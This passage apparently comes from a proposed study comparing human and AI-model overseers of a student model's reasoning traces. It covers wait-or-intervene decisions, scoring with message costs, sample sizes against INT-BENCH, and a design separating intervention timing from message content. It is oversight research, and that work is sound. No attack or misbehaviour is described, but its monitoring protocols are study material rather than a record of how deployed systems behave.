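- **Decisions.** After each sentence, both must choose "wait" or "intervene", and both get one last choice at the end. In a second version, both say how many more sentences they want to read before deciding again. If the models' frequency drops sharply in that version, repeated asking was part of the cause.
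- **Goals and costs.** Both read the same instructions and the same scoring rule, for example one point for a right answer and a loss of 0.05 for each message. People receive a bonus based on their score. Models may not respond to the rule, in which case the researchers would learn that from the results instead of having to assume it.
- **Experience.** The two practice puzzles go into the models' prompts too, and the models keep a record of the earlier puzzles in a session, as people do in their heads.

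The traces should include many more that end in a right answer. With 60 of these and 60 that end in a wrong answer, 100 people per condition could each oversee six of each kind. That would give 600 human decisions on successful runs in each condition, compared with 30 in INT-BENCH. If ρ is 0.3, the margin of error on the rate of needless interventions would be about 6 percentage points. The analysis would use the hazard at each sentence, allow for differences between participants and report each model separately. Two people who don't know who wrote the messages would label a sample of them. If a model labels the rest, it would not be one of the overseers.

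The researchers could also separate the effect of when an overseer intervenes from the effect of what it says by having people and models write messages at the same points. A model would write a message for each prefix where a person intervened, and a person would write one for each prefix where a model did. The same student would then continue from each prefix twice, once with each message. If human and model messages worked equally well at the later points and equally badly at the earlier ones, people's advantage would come from waiting. If the model's messages worked better at all points, people would be less useful overseers for a student that only needs the right answer, even though they wait longer.
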